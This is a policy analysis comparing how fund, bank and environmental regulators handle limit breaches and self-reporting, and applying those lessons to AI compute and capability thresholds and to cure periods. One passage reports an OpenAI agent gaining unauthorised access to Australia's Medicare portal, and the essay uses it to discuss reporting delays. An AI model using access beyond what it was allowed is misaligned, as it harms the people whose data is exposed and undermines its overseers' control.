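A concentration limit restricts how much money a fund or bank may have at stake in any one company. Changes in market prices alone can put a fund or bank over the limit, so financial regulators have had to decide how long to allow for correcting the breach. Their rules are more detailed than any in AI law, but they rely on conditions that most AI thresholds don't meet.

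### Why funds and banks have concentration limits

A fund that keeps 60% of its money in one company could lose most of its investors' savings if that company collapses. The EU therefore limits concentration in UCITS, the standard type of fund that firms sell to the public. A UCITS may usually hold no more than 10% of its assets in one company's shares. All its holdings above 5% may together make up no more than 40% of its assets, so it can't hold ten companies at 10% each.

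Banks face the same danger from their borrowers. A bank must hold capital, mostly its owners' money, to absorb losses. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international standard *Large exposures*, the usual capital requirements assume that a bank lends to infinitely many small borrowers. But a bank that lends much of its money to one company can fail when that company does.

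The standard therefore limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty (a borrower or anyone else who might fail to pay it) to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the most reliable kind. A bank with €10 billion of this capital may have up to €2.5 billion of exposure to one counterparty. If that counterparty paid nothing, the bank would still have three quarters of its Tier 1 capital. The limit is 15% between the most important global banks, since the failure of one could cause others to fail.

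A bank must treat connected companies as one borrower, for example if one controls the other or if one's financial problems would probably spread to the other. Otherwise a company could borrow up to the limit through each of its subsidiaries. A compute cap would need a similar rule for developers that split a model's training between affiliated companies.

The United States tightened its limits after the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2018) explains that the earlier limits often left out derivatives and did not apply to a banking group as a whole. The new limit was 25% of Tier 1 capital for groups with more than $250 billion in assets. The time groups had to comply was a grace period rather than a cure period. It ran until January 2020 for the most important groups and until July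 for the rest, according to *Financial Services Management* (2020), a summary by the consultancy FedFin.

### A worked example of a passive breach

Suppose a €100 million fund may hold no more than 10% of its value in any one company's shares, and it has €9.5 million in one company. If that company's share price rises by 20% and nothing else changes, the holding is worth €11.4 million and the whole fund €101.9 million. The holding then makes up 11.2% of the fund, which is over the limit even though the manager bought nothing.

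Ten per cent of the fund is now €10.19 million, so the manager can comply by selling about €1.21 million of the shares and keeping the money in the fund. If the manager pays the money out to investors instead, the fund shrinks and the manager has to sell about €1.34 million.

The breach could also end without a sale. If new investors put in €12.1 million and the manager spends none of it on these shares, the holding falls to exactly 10%. The same happens if the fund's other investments rise by 13.4%, or if the share price falls by 11.8%.

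While the breach lasts, the fund is only slightly more exposed than the rules allow. If the company's shares became worthless, the fund would lose €1.21 million (about 1.2% of its assets) more than if it had already sold the excess.

### How funds correct breaches

Article 57 of *Directive 2009/65/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the EU law on UCITS funds, applies when a fund exceeds a limit for reasons beyond its control. The fund must make correcting the breach "a priority objective for its sales transactions", while taking due account of its investors' interests. The article sets no deadline, so a manager can spread the sale over several weeks if a quick sale would get a poor price, but should not sell other holdings first without a good reason.

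The same article lets countries exempt a new fund from most of the limits for six months after its authorisation, as long as the fund still spreads its risks. A new fund needs time to build a portfolio, and its first few purchases might otherwise break the limits.

Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, has more detailed rules. CSSF (2024) tells funds to classify each breach as passive or active. A passive breach happens for reasons beyond the fund's control, such as a change in market prices. The fund must correct it within a reasonable time, and its directors must monitor it until then. The fund does not have to notify the CSSF or calculate a loss. Non-UCITS funds that invest in hard-to-sell assets may keep the excess if this is better for investors and they can justify it.

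Every other breach is active, including those caused by deliberate decisions, human error, computer failures, or a failure to act when the fund could have foreseen or avoided the breach.

The CSSF (2024) FAQ gives the example of a fund that may keep no more than 20% of its assets on deposit with one bank. A bond matures and the repayment pushes the deposit over the limit. The breach is active because the fund knew when the bond would mature, even though nobody made a decision that day. A fund that calls a breach passive has to be able to justify that.

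A UCITS must correct an active breach as soon as it discovers it and must notify the CSSF. It does not necessarily have to sell the shares whose purchase caused the breach. For instance, if a purchase brings the total of all holdings that each exceed 5% to 43%, the fund can reduce an older holding to bring the total back under 40%. The fund must receive compensation for any loss the breach caused, and it keeps any profit.

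A fund's duty to correct a breach starts when it discovers the breach, but the loss is usually calculated from the trade that caused the breach to the trade that ended it. A fund that fails to look for breaches therefore has longer to correct them but risks owing more. An AI law could likewise start the deadline for acting at discovery, while increasing the penalty with every day, or every FLOP, since the threshold was crossed.

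The CSSF also requires funds to choose in advance how they will calculate losses, so they cannot pick whichever method gives the lowest figure. This supports the earlier suggestion that a compute cap should specify the counting method before training begins.

### The Sarasin case in Ireland

In July 2017, an investment manager working for Sarasin Funds Management (Ireland) was about to merge one fund into another. It had sold nearly all of the first fund's assets and did not want investors to miss a rise in the market while their money was in cash. On 5 July it put 94.49% of the fund into a single exchange-traded fund, knowing that this broke both the legal limit of 20% and the 10% limit in the fund's own prospectus. Two days later it sold the holding and completed the merger.

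The Central Bank of Ireland (2021) fined Sarasin €385,000, after a 30% discount for settling. It imposed the fine even though the breach was corrected within two days and the manager had found, with the other parties' agreement, that investors were due no compensation. But Sarasin had also supervised its contractors badly. Its board had recorded receiving monthly reports that it never received, and for 11 weeks nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance. The fine therefore does not show how much Sarasin would have been fined for the two-day breach alone.

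If the law had given Sarasin a 30-day cure period for every kind of breach, the manager could have made the same investment, planning to sell within 30 days and avoid a penalty. Any cure period for AI thresholds should therefore exclude deliberate breaches.

The central bank learned of the breach from the fund's depositary, an independent company that holds a fund's assets and has a legal duty to report certain breaches. Sarasin's board did not find out until 1 September, eight weeks after the investment. A regulator that relied on the board would have learned of the breach later and might never have learned of it.

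The depositary, however, did not notify the central bank until 14 August, more than five weeks after the fund had returned to compliance. This delay did little harm because the breach was already over. In the same time, the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier calculations could perform about 13 times as much computation as a 10^25 FLOP cap would allow, so an independent checker for AI training would have to report within hours.

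### How much time banks have

The Basel standard requires a bank to tell its supervisor about a breach immediately and to correct it rapidly. It doesn't define "rapidly", so regulators have had to decide what it means.

A bank can also breach its limit passively. Suppose a bank with €10 billion of Tier 1 capital has lent one company €2.4 billion, which is under its limit of €2.5 billion. It then loses €1 billion on something unrelated. Its capital falls to €9 billion and its limit to €2.25 billion, so the loan is now €150 million too large. The bank can reduce the loan by that amount or raise €600 million of new capital.

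#### The EU's three-month guideline

In the EU, the bank must report the breach without delay, and its supervisor may give it a limited time to comply. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, has issued guidelines on how long that period should be. The guidelines have applied since January 2022 and, according to EBA (2021), differ only slightly from the draft.

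Under the EBA's final guidelines, published in Swedish as *Riktlinjer med kriterier för att bedöma de undantagsfall då institut överstiger gränsvärdena* (2021), the supervisor considers whether the breach was rare, unforeseeable and due to causes beyond the bank's control. If the breach does not meet these criteria, the bank should generally get no more than three months to comply. The same maximum applies to repeated breaches and to those that could seriously affect the bank's finances. A bank that gets longer must submit a plan with a detailed timetable, and should normally comply within a year.

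The supervisor can shorten the period if the bank was unreasonably slow to report the breach. This is a sensible incentive to report promptly, and an AI law could easily copy it. A developer that reported a breach the same day might get the full period to deal with the resulting model, while one that waited three weeks might get only a few days.

Under the guidelines, if a bank breaches the limit twice in 12 months for the same reason, the supervisor may decide that the second breach was not rare. Misreading the rules generally does not count as a cause beyond the bank's control. However, if other banks have similar breaches for the same reason, the supervisor may conclude that nobody could have foreseen it.

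A bank can have up to three months to correct even a breach it should have prevented, because it may need time to find a buyer for a loan or negotiate early repayment. The EBA's *Draft Guidelines specifying the criteria to assess the exceptional cases* (2021) adds that a bank in a poor financial position may need longer than a healthy one, because a rushed correction could weaken it further. The length of the period therefore depends partly on how hard the breach is to correct and partly on who was to blame.

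The draft also reports that, in a sample of about 120 banks, exposures above the limit averaged 0.24% of Tier 1 capital in September 2020. In some cases the excess was larger than all of a bank's Tier 1 capital, although these figures may include lending that is exempt from the limit. A rule written for the average breach would be far too lenient for the largest ones.

#### Why the EBA rejected automatic penalties

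The EBA considered two simpler approaches. One would deduct an amount from both the exposure and the bank's capital, so that the exposure always came out at no more than 25%:

deduction = (4 × exposure − capital) ÷ 3

For the bank with a €2.4 billion loan and €9 billion of capital, the deduction is €200 million. The loan then counts as €2.2 billion and the capital as €8.8 billion, which is exactly 25%. But the bank's limit for every other borrower also falls, from €2.25 billion to €2.2 billion. If it has lent €2.22 billion to a second company, that loan breaks the limit and leads to another deduction. The EBA feared that a chain of deductions could threaten the bank's stability.

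The other approach was to fine banks for every breach. Supervisors would not have to judge what a bank could have foreseen, because the fine would give the bank its own reason to prevent breaches. The EBA saw the appeal but thought the fine would be hard to set, since it could be too small to change a bank's behaviour or large enough to endanger the bank.

These objections are weaker for an AI cap. One overshoot would not automatically put a developer's other models over the limit, and a fine that hurt a developer would not put anyone's bank deposits at risk. Financial regulators are lenient partly to keep firms from failing, and an AI regulator would have less reason to be lenient.

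#### The American 90-day period

Under the US federal banking regulation *§ 252.78 Compliance* (eCFR), a company can avoid enforcement action for 90 days if it makes reasonable efforts to correct the breach. The breach must result solely from one of the listed causes, which include a fall in the company's capital, a merger, and a sudden, unforeseen change in a borrower's status. The Federal Reserve can also accept other causes.

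During the 90 days, the company may not enter further credit transactions with that borrower that would break the limit, unless the Federal Reserve grants a temporary exemption. The Federal Reserve can shorten or extend the period to protect the company or the country's financial stability, but it must tell the company first.

This is the closest financial precedent for an AI cure period because it sets a fixed time to correct a breach and imposes a restriction in the meantime. It also requires companies to comply at the end of every business day but normally to report their compliance only as of the end of each quarter.

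| Rule | Breach beyond the firm's control | Other breaches | Interim restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg, UCITS | Correct within a reasonable time; no notice to the regulator | Correct immediately, notify the regulator and make good any loss | None specified for passive breaches |
| EU banks | Possibly more than three months, but normally no more than a year | Generally no more than three months | The supervisor monitors the correction |
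| US banking groups | 90 days for listed causes, which the Federal Reserve can change | No protected period | No further credit that breaks the limit |

### Drift and planned growth

The fund in the example broke its limit without any action by its manager, but a model's training compute rises only while someone is running chips to train it. Nearly every breach of a fixed compute cap would therefore count as active under Luxembourg's definition, including one caused by a counting error or a job that someone forgot to stop. A scheduled training run is much like the maturing bond, since the developer can calculate in advance when it will pass the cap.

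Capability thresholds are harder to classify. A developer might train a model to write software and discover that it is also very good at breaking into computers. The developer chose to train the model but may not have intended or expected that ability.

The EBA's test would be useful here because it considers whether a bank with proper risk management could have foreseen the breach. A developer with proper risk management would test its models often and look for abilities that similar models had already shown. The comparison with other firms would also help establish what a developer could have foreseen. If a new prompting method revealed the same dangerous ability in five companies' models in one week, each company could reasonably say that it had not foreseen this. A company could not reasonably say so if it had missed an ability that its competitors reported six months earlier.

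### Ratios and running totals

A concentration limit is a ratio, so a firm can comply again by changing either number. A fund can sell some of the shares it holds or attract new investors, and a bank can reduce a loan or raise capital. Once the ratio is back under the limit, the breach has few lasting effects other than a gain or loss that can be settled in money.

A period for "returning to compliance" makes sense for a fund, which can sell its excess holdings. A developer can't remove the excess compute after a training run ends 12% over a cap, so lawmakers have to specify what the developer should do with the model instead.

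### The cost of correcting quickly

Extra time often makes a financial correction cheaper. If the fund sells its €1.21 million of excess shares in a single day and this lowers the price by 2%, investors lose about €24,000. For shares that few people trade, the price might fall by 15%, and the loss would be about €180,000. Buyers may also offer less if they know the fund has to sell, or if several funds holding the same rising share have to sell at once. Waiting a few weeks can therefore benefit the investors the limit protects.

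A developer that pauses training loses the use of its chips. At the 2025 price mentioned earlier, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $3.1 billion. If the developer spread that cost over five years, a pause would waste about $1.7 million a day, or $24 million in two weeks. The real cost could be higher if the delay lost customers, or lower if the developer could use the chips for other work.

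A day's pause is expensive, but it costs about as much next week as this week, and the run moves further past the cap while the developer waits. The main argument for cure periods in finance therefore doesn't apply to a run in progress.

The argument for a grace period is stronger once people are using the model. If thousands of businesses had built a model into their products and the developer had to withdraw it overnight, some of those products would stop working. The customers would bear much of the loss, as a fund's investors do in a forced sale. A regulator could reasonably give customers a few weeks to switch if the developer could disable the dangerous functions immediately. If the developer could not, the disruption from an immediate withdrawal would probably be worth accepting.

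### Harm and profit during the window

The breach does no harm if nothing happens to the company while the fund is over its limit. If the company fails during that time, the additional loss is about €1.2 million, and it falls on the investors who would have benefited from a slower sale.

A Luxembourg fund does not have to report a passive breach at all, whereas a bank must report every breach immediately. Banks probably face stricter rules partly because a bank's failure can hurt many people who never chose to do business with it. AI thresholds also mostly protect people who have no stake in the developer, so by the same reasoning, an AI developer should have to report a breach at least as quickly as a bank.

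The American ban on new credit prevents the excess from growing but leaves the existing loan in place. This is reasonable because the bank does nothing new by keeping the loan for another day. A model in use, however, can receive new requests and take new actions every day, so the risk can keep growing even if training is frozen. An interim restriction for AI therefore has to cover the use of the model as well as further training.

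The rewards for delaying a correction also differ. A bank that keeps €150 million of excess lending for 90 days at 5% interest earns about €1.8 million, but could lose the whole €150 million if the borrower fails. Fund managers in Luxembourg have even less to gain from an active breach, because the fund keeps any profit and must be compensated for any loss.

An AI developer that delays a halt may gain a better model, and perhaps a lead over its competitors, while other people bear most of the risk. A law modeled on Luxembourg's approach could remove most of the profit from delaying by forbidding the developer from using or selling any version saved after it crossed the threshold. Tarnwick, the invented developer, had to follow a similar rule.

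### Who checks the figures

Anyone with a list of a fund's holdings can look up their market prices and calculate whether the fund is over a limit. The depositary has such a list and does not work for the manager. Banks must regularly report to their supervisors on their large exposures, including their 20 largest, even if these are well within the limit.

A fund with a holding of 11.2% against a limit of 10% is 12% over the limit, and nobody would seriously dispute that. Estimates of a developer's training compute are much less certain, so an outsider might be unable to show that a training run was 12% over a cap.

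The depositary in the Sarasin case was useful because it had both the information and a legal duty to report it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a cloud provider that rents chips to a developer and knows how many hours the developer has used them. But a cloud provider has no general duty to tell a regulator when a customer passes a threshold, and a developer that owns its data centres has no such provider.

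### Where financial rules are a better model

Financial rules suit an AI threshold better when the measured quantity can fall, or when something outside the developer's control can push it over the threshold. No known AI law applies them this way, so the adaptations below are inferences.

#### Limits on cluster size or speed

A developer with too many chips can disconnect some of them, just as a fund can sell shares. Suppose a law limits a cluster's peak speed to 10^20 FLOP/s, and two companies with 60,000 H100s each merge and connect their clusters. At 990 TFLOP/s per chip, the combined cluster has a peak speed of about 1.19 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 19% over the limit. Disconnecting about 19,000 chips would bring it back under.

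The American banking rule would treat a merger as an acceptable cause of the breach and could allow 90 days to correct it. Luxembourg's definition would class the breach as active, because the companies could have foreseen it. The Luxembourg approach seems better here, since the companies don't have to connect their clusters before checking the total.

A cluster could also exceed the limit passively. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and a law might measure a cluster by the fastest number format its software supports. If the manufacturer released an update that added a faster format, the cluster's official speed could suddenly double, even though the operator had bought nothing and might not have wanted the update.

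In either case, the operator could switch off the excess chips the same day but might need months to sell them or move them to another site. As with the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips, the cure period should cover the sale or move, provided the chips stay off in the meantime. This would correct only the hardware, so a model the operator had trained on the oversized cluster would need a separate rule.

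#### Thresholds relative to the largest current model

A law could define its threshold as a share of the compute used for the largest current model. A developer could then cross the threshold because of someone else's actions.

Suppose special duties apply to any model trained with more than 10% as much compute as the largest model on the market. The largest model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. Tarnwick's model used 4 × 10^25, so it has no special duties. The leading developer then withdraws its model, and the largest one left used 3 × 10^26. The threshold falls to 3 × 10^25, which puts Tarnwick's model over it. Three months later, another company releases a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which raises the threshold to 6 × 10^25 and puts Tarnwick's model back under it.

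Tarnwick did no training during this time, so the crossing was passive, and it later reversed. Ninety days to meet the new duties would be fair and would save Tarnwick from setting up expensive procedures it would soon not need. The regulator could still ask for immediate notice, which takes little effort.

But a relative threshold would make a poor cap. A percentage limit works for a bank because a bank with more capital can survive a larger loss. When one company trains a larger model, the public is no better able to survive a dangerous model from another. If every developer trained larger models, a relative cap would rise too.

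#### Thresholds that a regulator lowers

The EBA accepts that a breach may be beyond a bank's control if a court ruling or official decision changes how the rules are interpreted and leaves the bank too little time to adapt. The same applies if another party's unexpected decision ends an exemption. An AI developer would be in a similar position if a regulator lowered a threshold or began counting a kind of compute it had previously left out.

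If the threshold is a trigger, the developer needs time to write reports and run tests, and a period like the American 90 days would be suitable. If it is a cap, the breach is passive but still irreversible. Suppose a developer lawfully trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the government then lowers the cap from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24. Punishing the developer would be unfair, and giving it 90 days to reduce the total would be pointless because the compute has already been used. The law should instead prohibit further training immediately and allow time to decide whether the model can stay in use under restrictions.

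The length of the grace period should also depend on why the threshold changed. A few months' delay would probably do little harm if a regulator lowered the threshold because algorithms had gradually become more efficient. But if the regulator lowered it because someone had found that models just below the old threshold can help people make biological weapons, the Federal Reserve's power to shorten the 90 days would be a useful precedent.

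Developers should not be able to use the change as an excuse if they had enough warning. If a regulator announced in March that a lower cap would apply from September, a developer that started a six-month training run in June could have foreseen the breach. Under Luxembourg's definition, the breach would be active, and the developer should get no more leniency than one that broke the old cap.

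## When self-reporting works

Regulators mostly depend on developers to tell them about a breach, because developers hold the training logs and test results. A developer has little reason to report a breach if doing so leaves it worse off than keeping quiet. Economists have studied this choice for decades, often in the context of pollution, and have worked out how much leniency a regulator needs to offer.

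### The choice between reporting and keeping quiet

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled a law under which anyone who admits a violation pays a reduced penalty, while anyone who keeps quiet pays the full penalty if caught. A risk-neutral developer, which cares only about its average cost, reports a breach if:

R ≤ p × F

R is the reduced penalty, F is the full penalty and p is the chance that the authority would catch the developer anyway.

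Suppose the full fine, F, is €300 million, which is 3% of a turnover of €10 billion, and the probability of detection, p, is 0.2. Keeping quiet costs the developer €60 million on average, so the penalty for self-reporting, R, can be at most €60 million if it is to encourage reporting. A 50% discount would leave €150 million to pay, so the developer would do better to keep quiet. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often too small for this reason. A risk-averse developer would pay somewhat more than €60 million to be certain of its penalty.

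This kind of leniency saves the authority work without making breaches cheaper. Suppose an authority supervises 50 developers, ten of which are over a cap. If nobody reports, it examines ten developers at random and expects to catch two violators and collect €600 million. If it offers R = €60 million, all ten violators report and pay the same €600 million in total. The authority then knows about every breach and examines one in five of the remaining 40 developers, which takes eight examinations instead of ten.

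The regulator must still examine developers that report nothing. If it cut its examinations to one developer in 20, a developer that hid a breach would pay only €15 million on average, compared with €60 million if it reported the breach, so it would have no financial reason to report.

Examination errors also weaken the incentive to self-report. If examiners miss a quarter of the breaches they look for, the average cost of keeping quiet falls from €60 million to €45 million. Capabilities are harder to test than compute is to measure, so a discount large enough for compute might be too small for capabilities.

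Kaplow and Shavell also explain why some violators keep quiet even when the discount is right on average. They may underestimate the risk of getting caught, or not realise they have broken a rule. Others know their own chance of getting caught is unusually low. A developer with its own data centres and a small, loyal team could reasonably put itself in that group.

### Profit from staying over the threshold

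The basic model leaves out something important about AI. A developer that reports a breach usually has to stop training or withdraw the model, and so gives up whatever it would have earned by carrying on. If G is that profit, and the developer would keep it even if caught later, it reports only if:

R + G ≤ p × F

If a developer gives up €40 million in profit (G) by reporting a breach, the highest reduced fine (R) that still makes reporting worthwhile falls from €60 million to €20 million. If it gives up €100 million, even a full waiver of the fine is not enough, and the authority would have to raise the chance of detection to at least one in three. A chance of one in four would be enough if the authority could also seize the profit from any developer it caught.

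A cure period without an interim restriction makes the problem worse. Suppose Tarnwick, the invented developer, discovers that a training run has passed a cap, and each further day of training is worth €2 million to it. The law gives Tarnwick 30 days from discovery to correct the breach and lets it keep training in the meantime. Tarnwick pays no fine whether it reports and stops on the first day or the last, but waiting until the last day leaves it nearly €60 million better off. Even if the regulator finds out on day 15, Tarnwick still has 15 days to correct the breach.

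An interim restriction can remove this advantage if it applies from the moment the breach is discovered and if breaking it is a separate offence that a later correction does not excuse. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty must be at least €10 million for each day of further training to cancel out the daily gain of €2 million. A restriction that began only when Tarnwick reported would discourage reporting, because reporting would then cost it €2 million a day.

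The regulator could also make the reduced penalty grow with delay. If the penalty started at zero and rose by €3 million a day, Tarnwick would lose more than it gained by waiting. But the penalty would reach €60 million after 20 days, and a developer that had already waited that long would be better off hiding the breach. A sliding scale therefore works best for developers that quickly discover their breaches and decide whether to report them.

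Leniency should also shrink as the authority's evidence grows. Kaplow and Shavell would reduce the penalty much more for someone who confesses when the police know little than for someone who waits until the case against him is strong. But under the Texas law described earlier, a company that waits for the attorney general's letter can still avoid the penalty, so it gains nothing by coming forward first.

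### Reporting while the damage can still be limited

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, considered violations whose damage the violator can still reduce afterwards, such as a chemical spill. A firm that reports a spill always cleans it up as far as is worth the cost, but a firm that doesn't report cleans up only if the authority catches it. If the authority catches one in five unreported spills, the other four are not cleaned up.

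An early report about an AI model is most useful while only the developer has the weights, because most corrections fail once someone has stolen or published the weights. The discount for self-reporting should therefore depend on how much can still be corrected when the report arrives, as well as on how many days have passed.

Innes also found that self-reporting lets the government threaten tougher penalties at no extra cost, because firms that report don't pay them. If F rose to €600 million, a one-in-ten chance of detection would support an R of €60 million. A legal maximum, such as the AI Act's 3% of turnover, limits how far a regulator can raise F.

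### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency for self-reported violations since 1995. *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the revised version of EPA's Audit Policy, divides a penalty into a part that recovers what the company gained by breaking the rules and a part that punishes the company.

A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the punitive part of the penalty. If it meets all but the first, which is finding the violation through a systematic check such as an audit, it pays a quarter of the punitive part. Suppose the full penalty is $1 million, of which $300,000 is the company's gain from the violation and $700,000 is punitive. A company that met the other eight conditions would owe $300,000 if it found the violation systematically and $475,000 if by chance. EPA may also waive the gain if it is insignificant.

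The company must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, and must normally correct it within 60 days of discovery. If it needs longer, for instance to buy equipment, it must tell EPA before the 60 days are up.

Under EPA's definition, a company discovers a violation when any officer, employee or agent of the facility has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that there may be one. The company can't delay the start of the reporting period by keeping an engineer's suspicions from its managers. If a company is unsure whether a violation occurred, EPA recommends that it report anyway and let the authorities decide. An AI law could use the same definition, so that the reporting period would start when an engineer saw total compute pass the cap, even if the board took another month to confirm it.

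EPA refuses leniency in several situations. The right-hand column of the table suggests what the same exclusions might cover under an AI law.

| EPA gives no leniency if | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| The same or a closely related violation occurred at the facility within three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities within five | The developer exceeded a threshold in the past three years |
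| The violation caused serious harm, or may have posed an imminent and substantial danger | Someone used the model in an attack |
| The company broke an order or a settlement | The developer broke an order to pause training |
| A legally required monitor or test detected the violation | A compulsory compute meter recorded the crossing |
| An authority, a whistleblower or a citizens' group got there first | An employee or cloud provider had already reported it |

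The exclusion for required monitoring would have a large effect on AI because the AI Act already requires providers of the most advanced models to test them. A provider whose required test revealed a new danger would get no credit for finding it. That is reasonable for a danger that any test meeting the legal requirement would have revealed, just as it is for a report that a meter sends automatically. But some companies may test more thoroughly than the law requires, and a regulator might want to reward them for it.

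### What happened after companies reported

Companies have used the policy widely. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The law firm Goldberg Segalla cites EPA figures of roughly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020. EPA refused leniency because of serious harm or danger fewer than 12 times in those 25 years. These figures don't show whether serious violations were rare or whether the companies responsible for them kept quiet because they expected a refusal.

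Better evidence comes from studies of what facilities did after self-reporting. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They combined records of self-reported violations with inspection data from 1991 to 2003 and with facilities' reports of one-off toxic releases, such as those from spills and burst tanks. Nearly 3,500 facilities of all kinds reported violations under the Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003. Some were paperwork failures, while others involved missing pollution controls or illegal shipments of hazardous waste.

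Toffel and Short found that, on average, facilities that reported a violation and committed to police themselves later had fewer accidental toxic releases, and regulators inspected them less. But they found evidence of fewer releases only among facilities that already had clean records, and regulators did not significantly reduce their inspections of facilities with poor records.

In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that companies that reported violations improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, which suggests that the lighter inspections were warranted. However, facilities chose whether to report, so some of the improvement may reflect what kind of company comes forward. Most earlier research on self-regulation in general had found little connection with better performance. Toffel and Short think the Audit Policy differs because admitting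 a violation is risky, so a company with a lot to hide is less likely to do so.

Some of that risk comes from the regulator. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag", and two inspectors disagreed about whether it made them more suspicious. A company that expects a report to bring extra inspections will weigh them, as well as R, against reporting.

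The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a study by Short of hundreds of facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. It found that companies that committed to police themselves did better under certain conditions, and that the commitment helped more when regulators watched them than when regulators warned them. All these facilities had an established system of inspections. AI regulators oversee only a handful of large developers, most with short compliance records, and have no comparable inspectors. The environmental studies therefore support leniency as an addition to outside checks, but provide little evidence of what it would achieve without them.

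### Who could check a developer's report

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using confidential information, including staff interviews and records of how developers allocate their compute. Most outside assessments today rely on public information. When developers grant more access, they can heavily influence what the assessors examine and publish.

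Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An auditor today might therefore catch a counting error in the logs but miss a training run that the developer had left out of them.

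Audits are also slow. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. A yearly audit would be of little use for the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier calculations, which passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

A cloud provider can often track a developer's chip-hours as they accumulate, but it may not know whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also split a training run among providers. If it divided 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among three, each would see only 4 × 10^25, well below a cap of 10^26. Billing records also don't show what the finished model can do.

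Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer's offices, would be better placed to notice when a model crosses a capability threshold. They could test each new version themselves and ask about odd results the same day. But they depend on the developer to tell them which models exist, and they may become reluctant to report a team after sharing an office with it for a year.

Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate concealment, because someone inside the company usually has to do the concealing. Suppose 50 employees know about a hidden breach and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will report it that month is about 40%. On its own, that would double the €60 million average cost of keeping quiet in the first example. The developer could lower the chance of a report by telling fewer people,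 and employees who fear for their jobs or their shares may say nothing.

The table is an inference from what each group can see, as no known study has compared them.

| Who checks | Crossing a compute threshold | Crossing a capability threshold | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Yes, if the records are complete | Partly, by reviewing or repeating tests | Weeks or months |
| Cloud providers | Yes, for large runs on their own chips | No | Hours or days |
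| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they can see the running total | Yes, for models they can test | Days |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if they work on the run or its accounts | Yes, if they know the results | Unpredictable |

A regulator would do best to combine a cloud provider's records with embedded evaluators, since each covers much of what the other misses, and to protect whistleblowers in case both fail. Fund regulators get a similar benefit from depositaries. EPA's rule that a company loses leniency once a whistleblower comes forward would also help, because a developer would have to report before any employee did to qualify.

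### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. The problem was the agent's access, not a breach of a compute or capability threshold, so the case is useful here only because it shows how long a report can take.

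At least 72 days passed between the access and OpenAI's report to the government. OpenAI took at least a month to discover the access. Better monitoring might have shortened that delay, but a discount for reporting could not have, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it learned of the access. A reporting rule is meant to shorten this second delay.

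Deadlines from other rules offer a comparison, though they did not necessarily apply. Under the EPA's 21-day deadline, the report would have been on time only if OpenAI had discovered the access on or after 20 August. Under the EU Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, it would have been late no matter when in August OpenAI discovered the access.

An intrusion also has a victim, who may find traces of it and complain. When a training run passes 10^26 FLOP, nobody outside the company loses anything that day or has reason to look. A threshold breach is therefore probably less likely to be detected than an incident like this one, and a regulator would have to offer a larger discount on the penalty to persuade a company to report it.

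### Whether leniency invites breaches

A developer could abuse a lenient rule by exceeding a cap on purpose, finishing its experiment and then confessing to get the lower penalty. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the discount doesn't encourage this as long as R stays close to p × F, because a developer considering a breach expects to lose €60 million whether it confesses or not. A full waiver does encourage it, because a developer that plans to confess from the start risks no penalty.

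The usual safeguard is to refuse leniency for deliberate and repeated breaches. Under EPA's policy, a company remains open to prosecution if its managers knowingly took part in a violation or deliberately ignored it. An AI regulator could look for similar evidence in training plans and internal messages. This safeguard makes it hard to plan on leniency, but a developer that knows it will pay the full €300 million has no reason to report, so the authority has to find these breaches itself. However, a deliberate breach often involves more people than an accidental one, and any of them might disclose it.

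The regulator can also make the developer give up whatever it gained. EPA does this partly so that law-abiding companies don't lose out to rule-breakers. But surrendering the gain makes reporting more expensive. Suppose Tarnwick gained €50 million from a breach and would have to hand it over whether it confessed or got caught. If it keeps quiet, it has a one-in-five chance of losing €350 million (the €300 million fine plus the gain), an average of €70 million. To get Tarnwick to report, the regulator can therefore fine it at most €20 million on top of the €50 million. If the gain is more than €75 million, Tarnwick will keep quiet even if the regulator waives the whole fine.

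A large training run could easily be worth more than that. Even if confessing carried no fine, a developer that gained €300 million from a run would confess and surrender the gain only if the chance of detection was at least one in two. Some of the gain, such as what the engineers learned, cannot be surrendered. The more valuable the run, the less leniency can achieve and the more the regulator has to rely on outside checks.

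EPA's exclusion for serious danger is harder to defend for AI. A regulator most needs to hear from a developer that finds its model can help people make a biological weapon, and the exclusion would give that developer a reason to stay silent. A better rule would reduce the fine for a developer that reported such a model within hours, while leaving it liable for any harm the model had already done.

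## Automated limits: stop, warn or settle afterwards

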